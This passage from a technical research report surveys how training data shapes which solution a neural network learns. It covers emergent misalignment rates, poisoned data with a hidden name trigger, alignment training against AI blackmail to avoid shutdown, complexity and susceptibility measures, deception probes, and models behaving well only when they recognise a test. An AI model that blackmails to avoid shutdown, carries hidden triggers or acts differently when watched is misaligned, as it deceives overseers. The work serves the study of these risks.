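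Measured misalignment rates vary with the scoring method. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model on harmless but unusual data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed bad values from bad data. Zhang and colleagues also found some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted answers from an online chemistry forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

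The basic effect survives these criticisms. Rao and colleagues reproduced it themselves, Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, and Epifano measured a rate of 28.5% in a 14-billion-weight model, using three AI judges that largely agreed. But no single rate has held up as a measure of how harmful a model has become, and neither has the idea that a recognisable internal event marks the change. It is still unclear whether a single model's behavior changes abruptly or gradually.

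### Correcting bad examples and removing them

If the amount of bad data determined the outcome, removing some of it should help in proportion. Epifano tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 bad medical answers mixed with an equal number of ordinary chats. Some of the bad answers were then either deleted or replaced with correct answers to the same questions. Every version trained for the same 857 updates:

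| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the distinct bad examples barely changed the misalignment rate, while correcting the same examples instead cut it in half. After deletion, "give bad medical advice" still fits all the medical data, whereas corrected answers contradict it. Part of the benefit came from correct medical answers in general. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to *new* medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction.

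Harmful examples also differ in their influence. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of them lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on the examples chosen.

The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment also depends on the type of data. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of incorrect examples while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, while for code it appeared at 75%. The researchers warn against treating these figures as safe limits, because others have altered models' behavior with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

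### Clean data that makes poisoned data work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

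A model can pick up a trait from text with no visible trace of it, much as OLMo 3 became more sycophantic from neutral-looking comparisons. Surprisingly, the model picked up German only when clean lists were mixed with the poisoned ones. Longer training does not explain this, because the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data also produced none, so the effect does not come from just any extra data. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

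The explanation is again that two solutions fit the training data equally well. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so a model can learn to associate the German trait with either. It tends to associate the trait with the task, because the task takes up much more of the prompt and learning this association requires only a small change in the weights. The trait then does not appear in ordinary conversation, where there is no number task. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so associating the trait with the name fits the data better.

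Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model. The strength of the trait when someone mentions the name, as a share of the teacher's, is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name, with $c$ much larger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives:

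| Clean examples | Match with the poisoned task ($q$) | Strength of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 76% |

These constants were not measured, so the closeness of 76% to the observed 72% is little evidence for the formula. The formula does explain why clean data must resemble the poisoned data and why, with very few poisoned examples, no amount of clean data is enough. But it fails for a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, which learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

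The same thing happened with misalignment, though the effect was smaller. When training examples contain cheating, developers sometimes add an instruction that openly asks for it, so that the model connects cheating with the instruction and behaves well without it. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. When all of them showed cheating under such an instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before this training. When only 20% showed cheating and the rest were honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal instruction stayed at 4.5%.

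The total number of examples was fixed, so the mixture contained fewer bad examples, yet it produced a model with worse hidden behavior. A developer who tested the cheating examples on their own would have judged them nearly harmless. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and the misalignment figures are each run's highest rate during training. They therefore show that the danger exists, but not how common it is in practice.

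### Alignment data that works far from the test

Good behavior can spread beyond its training examples too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well, and later on conversations in which it advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma:

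| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, although they resembled the test much less. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. Training on test-like dilemmas is therefore inefficient, and it is also risky because it can lower the score developers watch while leaving similar faults elsewhere.

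The quality of the answers mattered most. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to follow its constitution more closely, and without this step the misalignment rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers work because they teach the reasons for acting well, which good actions alone don't specify. In this report's terms, many solutions fit a set of refusals to blackmail, including "don't blackmail", but fewer fit a varied set of judgments with explanations.

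Data that contain no demonstrations of the tested behavior can also help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, the documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories seem to change what the model predicts an AI character will be like, which then affects what it learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a more direct case, in which two models received identical alignment fine-tuning but adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents describing different intended behavior.

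Kutasov and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-sized Claude models. A model that never acted harmfully in their dilemmas could still do so in others. The researchers also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

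## How a switch can be predicted, detected and steered

Developers who know both competing solutions can test for a switch directly. If they know only which behavior worries them, they can look for signs of it inside the model. If they know neither, they can still watch for changes in the model's complexity, although these don't show how its behavior will change.

### When both solutions are known

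A developer who knows both rules can generate many inputs, keep those on which the rules give different answers, and test every checkpoint on them.

Ordinary tests miss a switch because inputs on which the two rules disagree are usually rare. Suppose the rules disagree on one input in 1,000. A complete switch then changes ordinary accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a model with 90% accuracy on a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.3 points, so the change would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Averaging the loss over all inputs dilutes the change in the same way. On a test of 100 inputs on which the rules disagree, the same switch could take accuracy from 100% to 0%.

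If both solutions have exact formulas, as in the regression experiments, researchers can also measure how close a network is to each. A small test set can be enough. The paths Carroll and colleagues plotted for their networks looked much the same whether they used 16 test sequences or more.

Predicting when a switch will happen requires knowing how much the two solutions differ in loss and complexity. Marty and colleagues estimated both differences from small networks trained on one feature at a time, and their predicted crossovers correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. When the two solutions fit almost equally well, small errors in the estimated loss difference can change the prediction substantially. In the first worked example of the crossover formula, a complexity difference of 50 and a loss difference of 0.01 put the crossover at about 54,500 examples. If the true loss difference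 could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.014, the crossover could fall anywhere from about 38,000 to 96,000 examples.

Model size is another source of error. Wurgaft and colleagues' wider networks memorised more readily than narrow ones, so a forecast based only on narrow networks would have placed the switch too late. Small runs at several widths would show how the switch point moves with width. Each width also needs many random seeds, because individual runs switch at different points.

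### Estimating complexity from nearby weights

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, can be estimated without knowing what the competing solutions are. Researchers start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small random steps. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. The weights visited are approximately a sample from

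$$p(w) \propto e^{-n\beta L_n(w)} \cdot e^{-\gamma\,\|w - w^*\|^2/2}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it stays near $w^*$. The estimate is the average increase in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

For example, if the loss is $w^2$ and we ignore the pull, the average of $w^2$ over the sample is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. The same calculation for the flatter loss $w^4$ gives 1/4, which is also correct.

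The pull towards $w^*$ distorts the estimate. If the loss has curvature $\mu$ in some direction, that direction should add 1/2 to $\lambda$, but it actually adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

For their bracket networks, Wang and Murfet used $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 500$. With these settings, a direction with curvature 5 adds only 1/4, so the estimate depends on the sampler's settings as well as the network. It can be negative if the checkpoint isn't at a minimum, because the sampler then finds nearby weights with lower loss.

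A rise in $\hat\lambda$ while the loss falls suggests that the network has moved to a more complex solution. But refining an existing solution can have the same effect, and $\hat\lambda$ does not measure behavior. A developer who sees a jump could run saved checkpoints from before and after it on a large pool of unlabelled inputs. If the checkpoints disagreed on 0.5% of a million inputs, the developer would have 5,000 to examine for a pattern, which could help identify two solutions to test.

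Nobody knows the true value of $\lambda$ for large models, so researchers have to check the estimate $\hat\lambda$ indirectly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by compressing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. A solution with precisely set weights should need more levels. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the number of levels needed rose almost linearly with $\hat\lambda$ ($R^2 = 0.98$).

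This supports using $\hat\lambda$ to compare checkpoints of one model, but it doesn't show that the estimates have the correct absolute scale, which a crossover forecast needs. If every estimate were half the true value, the fit would be just as linear, but the predicted crossover in the example above would be about 25,000 examples instead of 54,500. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

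Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. Standard sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer near the trained solution. When the researchers made the pull toward that solution strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except the pull.

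They also tested whether complexity identifies the parts of the model that matter for a task. They estimated the complexity of each of the model's 144 components and measured how much removing that component changed the model's predictions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on strings of brackets and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Over training, a related measure of how steeply the loss rises around a component changed along with that component's importance. Most of this was a trend shared by the whole model, so the measure may help detect when a model is changing but is less useful for identifying which components are changing.

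### How a model responds to changes in its data

In physics, a *susceptibility* measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence, such as a magnetic field. For a neural network, the influence is a small change in the training data. Choose a quantity $\phi$ that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test set. Its susceptibility to a training example $x$ is

$$\chi_x = -\text{Cov}\left(\phi,\ \ell_x - L\right)$$

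where $\ell_x$ is the loss on $x$, $L$ is the average loss, and the covariance is over sampled weights near the trained ones. A positive value predicts that giving $x$ more weight in training would raise $\phi$, and a negative value predicts that it would lower it. For example, if nearby weights that do better than average on $x$ also tend to do better on the test set, more weight on $x$ should lower the test loss. Researchers can estimate this for every training example without retraining the model.

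Susceptibilities can change sign as a network learns. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the motion of particles in a box. They measured the attention heads' susceptibility, which is how the loss would respond to more collisions in the data when only those heads varied. Early in training, more collisions would have raised the loss. The susceptibility then quickly became negative, just as the network's error on colliding particles fell sharply. The whole network's susceptibility stayed flat, so detecting the change depended on measuring the right component.

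They also used susceptibilities to choose training data for a transformer that generates grids of filled and empty cells with a connected path from bottom to top. The measurements suggested that sparser grids would make the path easier to learn. Retraining confirmed this. Models given more of the sparse grids learned faster, and models given more of the dense ones learned more slowly. Both experiments concern new abilities rather than switches, and the researchers had to choose a relevant property of the data, such as collision force. However, testing many properties adds little compute, because most of the compute goes into sampling the weights.

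*Influence functions* estimate how one training example affects the loss on another. The classical version gives a single fixed value. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead estimate influence at each checkpoint, as the negative covariance between the losses on the two examples. They predict that influence can peak during a switch. If a Bayesian learner gives probability $\pi$ to one solution and $1-\pi$ to another, the covariance includes the term

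$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example $i$. If both differences are 4, this term is about 0.16 when $\pi$ is 1% and 4 when $\pi$ is 50%. The peak is highest for examples on which the solutions disagree most, so it could help researchers find separating examples even if they don't know the solutions in advance.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned the properties of plants and animals. At first, training on "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow", because the network was still learning to tell animals from plants. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. Removing an example only around its peak influence changed the losses more than removing it at other times. In language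 models, the influence of structurally important tokens, such as delimiters, changed suddenly at known stages of training.

The sampler only explores weights near the current ones, so it may miss a solution that is far away, as the hexagon may have been from the pentagon. A peak in influence is evidence of a transition, but a switch could also happen without one.

### Choosing which bracket rule a network learns

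Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to control whether networks learned to count brackets or check their nesting. Both rules fit the training strings equally well, so a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower $\lambda$. Changing the mix of strings can change which rule that is, even if both rules classify every string the same way. The effect could be large, since with 200,000 strings, raising one rule's $\lambda$ by 1 multiplies the odds against it by 200,000.

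They took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and measured how each of 1,024 training strings would affect $\lambda$. They then compared the three networks that rejected the most badly nested strings (about 91%) with the three that rejected the fewest (0%, 0.1% and 11%). To favour nesting, the best change in a string's weight is roughly proportional to

$$\chi_x^{\text{count}} - \chi_x^{\text{nest}}$$

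This assumes that the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in overall size. A string with a large positive value makes counting more complex relative to nesting.

Two recognisable kinds of string stood out:

- **Almost nested** strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". They should make the nesting rule more complex and so favour counting.
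- **Almost equal** strings have two more brackets of one type than the other, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones, as in ")))(". They should favour nesting.

Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them doesn't give the labels a reason to favour either rule. Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 rejected strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the other dataset, they removed 67,100 rejected strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

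| Training data | Average share of badly nested strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 49.7% |

All 100 networks learned to count when the training data had more almost nested strings. With more almost equal strings, more networks learned nesting than before, but the average of 49.7% doesn't mean exactly half did, because some networks' behavior was between the two rules.

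The results matched the explanation for only one of the datasets. Almost nested strings raised the estimated $\lambda$ of nesting networks and barely affected counting networks, as predicted. Almost equal strings lowered $\lambda$ for all networks, and most for those that used nesting, although they were predicted to raise it for counting networks. The networks still moved in the intended direction, but for a different reason. Susceptibilities describe the response to very small changes in the data, and replacing a third or more of the rejected strings is a large change.

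Wang and Murfet also used the method to control an *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" has appeared before, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". Their small language models had 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They used principal component analysis of the heads' susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit. They then trained four models at each of four settings, multiplying the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4.

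Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at 0, and formed sooner and more strongly at 2 and 4. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4 often had three. But in the runs compared, every modified model had a higher loss on ordinary text than the unmodified one.

The method takes a lot of compute at this scale. Training the small language model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model on one example). Measuring susceptibilities at one checkpoint took about 40 million, and all the measurements for the induction experiment took 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as much as training. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed for training grows faster with model size than the compute needed to measure a checkpoint.

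### Predicting language-model behavior from training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied this method to a preference model with 9 billion weights. Preference models often favour long, heavily formatted responses, partly because human raters do. The researchers used a benchmark that separates style from correctness by making the more elaborate response correct on easy questions and incorrect on hard ones.

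Researchers measured how each of 74,508 training comparisons would affect the loss on easy, normal and hard questions. They used these measurements to calculate weights for the comparisons that should make style less useful, then retrained the model on the weighted comparisons. Accuracy on hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. Accuracy on easy questions fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, as intended, and overall accuracy barely changed.

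Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on hard chat questions but stayed at about 29% on hard coding questions. It fell by 44.1 percentage points on easy questions where the model should prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small set of training comparisons in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Reducing the preference for length had also reduced the preference for full answers over refusals.

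The weights calculated for this model also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and had a weaker effect in a Llama model. This suggests the weights reflect something about the data as well as the original model. However, the researchers chose the strength of the intervention by trying several settings and checking benchmark scores. The result is good evidence that susceptibilities can be used to steer a large model in a chosen direction, but weaker evidence that they can be used to predict how much the model will change.

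The sycophancy experiments came closer to a forecast based only on the data. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the responses was a good predictor of the trained model's rate, and a developer could measure this ratio before training. This method would only work for traits the developer thought to measure, and only if the developer could identify who wrote the responses being compared.

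A more general approach would use *persona vectors*, the internal directions for character traits described earlier. To find one, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* prompts a model to show a trait, using 20 questions and five versions of the instruction. A developer could then measure how strongly proposed training data activate that direction. But the sycophancy results showed that data can activate a trait's direction without causing the behavior, and that neutral-looking data can cause the behavior. The developer would therefore need to check predictions based on this measurement against small training runs.

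Similar directions can be used to monitor a model during training. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built detectors for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in a Llama model with eight billion weights. They found directions in two ways, by taking the difference between the model's average activity with and without the behavior, and by training a classifier to separate the two cases. For deception and high-stakes situations, the classifier was better at detecting the behavior and the difference in averages was better at changing it. For sycophancy, the pattern was reversed. A direction that reliably detects a behavior may therefore be a poor way to control it.

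### Comparing the responses

Once developers expect or detect an unwanted switch, they have several ways to respond. Earlier experiments show where each one helped and where it failed:

| Response | What developers need | Where it helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training earlier | A reliable test of the wanted behavior | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, where harm appeared too early |
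| Add separating examples | Knowledge of both solutions, and correct labels | Game levels with the coin in different places | Models trained to choose option A, some of which still did so in other subjects |
| Correct systematic label errors | Knowledge of which labels are wrong | Bad medical advice, where correcting half of it halved misalignment | Mistakes that the raters can't recognise |
| Increase diversity | New data that don't introduce a new shortcut | Regression with more tasks | Chest X-rays from two hospitals |
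| Reweight existing examples | A measure of each solution or behavior | The bracket networks | The preference model's handling of unnecessary refusals |

Stopping training early works only if the model learns the wanted solution first. If the unwanted solution is simpler, stopping early preserves it. Developers also need correct answers to choose the stopping point, as the experiments with weak supervisors showed.

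Training examples on which the two solutions behave differently address the cause more directly, because they give the solutions different losses. A small number of these examples can be enough, but in the mazes, sometimes 10% of levels had to separate the goals. The labels must also be correct, or the examples will favour a model that copies the raters' mistakes.

Correcting labels helps only with mistakes that developers find, and it can't favor one solution over another when both fit the correct labels equally well.

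Diverse training data is most useful when developers don't know the competing solutions, since it may happen to include examples that distinguish them. Because this depends on chance, the effect of diversity is hard to predict, and in the grammar experiments it sometimes strengthened the wrong rule. If developers know which examples distinguish the solutions, adding those is more reliable than adding variety in general.

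### When a model recognises a test

All of these responses become less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it could then follow the wanted rule in tests and another rule elsewhere. Some bracket networks did something similar without detecting tests, by using one rule on familiar strings and another on unfamiliar ones.

Under the compression account, training would favour such a split only if the unwanted rule fits the training data outside the tests better than the wanted rule does, for instance because raters make predictable mistakes there. Suppose the wanted rule takes 5,000 bits to describe, the unwanted rule takes 500, and recognising tests takes 300. A model that uses both rules then takes 800 more bits to describe than one that always follows the wanted rule. If using the unwanted rule outside the tests shortens the encoding of the data by 0.01 bits per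 label, the split gives the shorter total description above 80,000 labels. If the model already learned to recognise tests in pretraining, fewer labels would be enough.

In this situation, adding separating examples that look like tests would reinforce the wanted rule only in tests. Stopping training early based on test scores would also give false reassurance. Internal detectors could fail in the same way if developers use them only on test-like inputs. Taking separating examples from ordinary use and correcting their labels would work better, because it removes the reason for the split.

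Developers can also check for a split by giving a model the same request with and without signs of a test, such as an obviously fictional company name. If the model's behavior changes, test scores are a poor guide to how it acts elsewhere. Even if it doesn't, the model may still be responding to signs that the developers missed.
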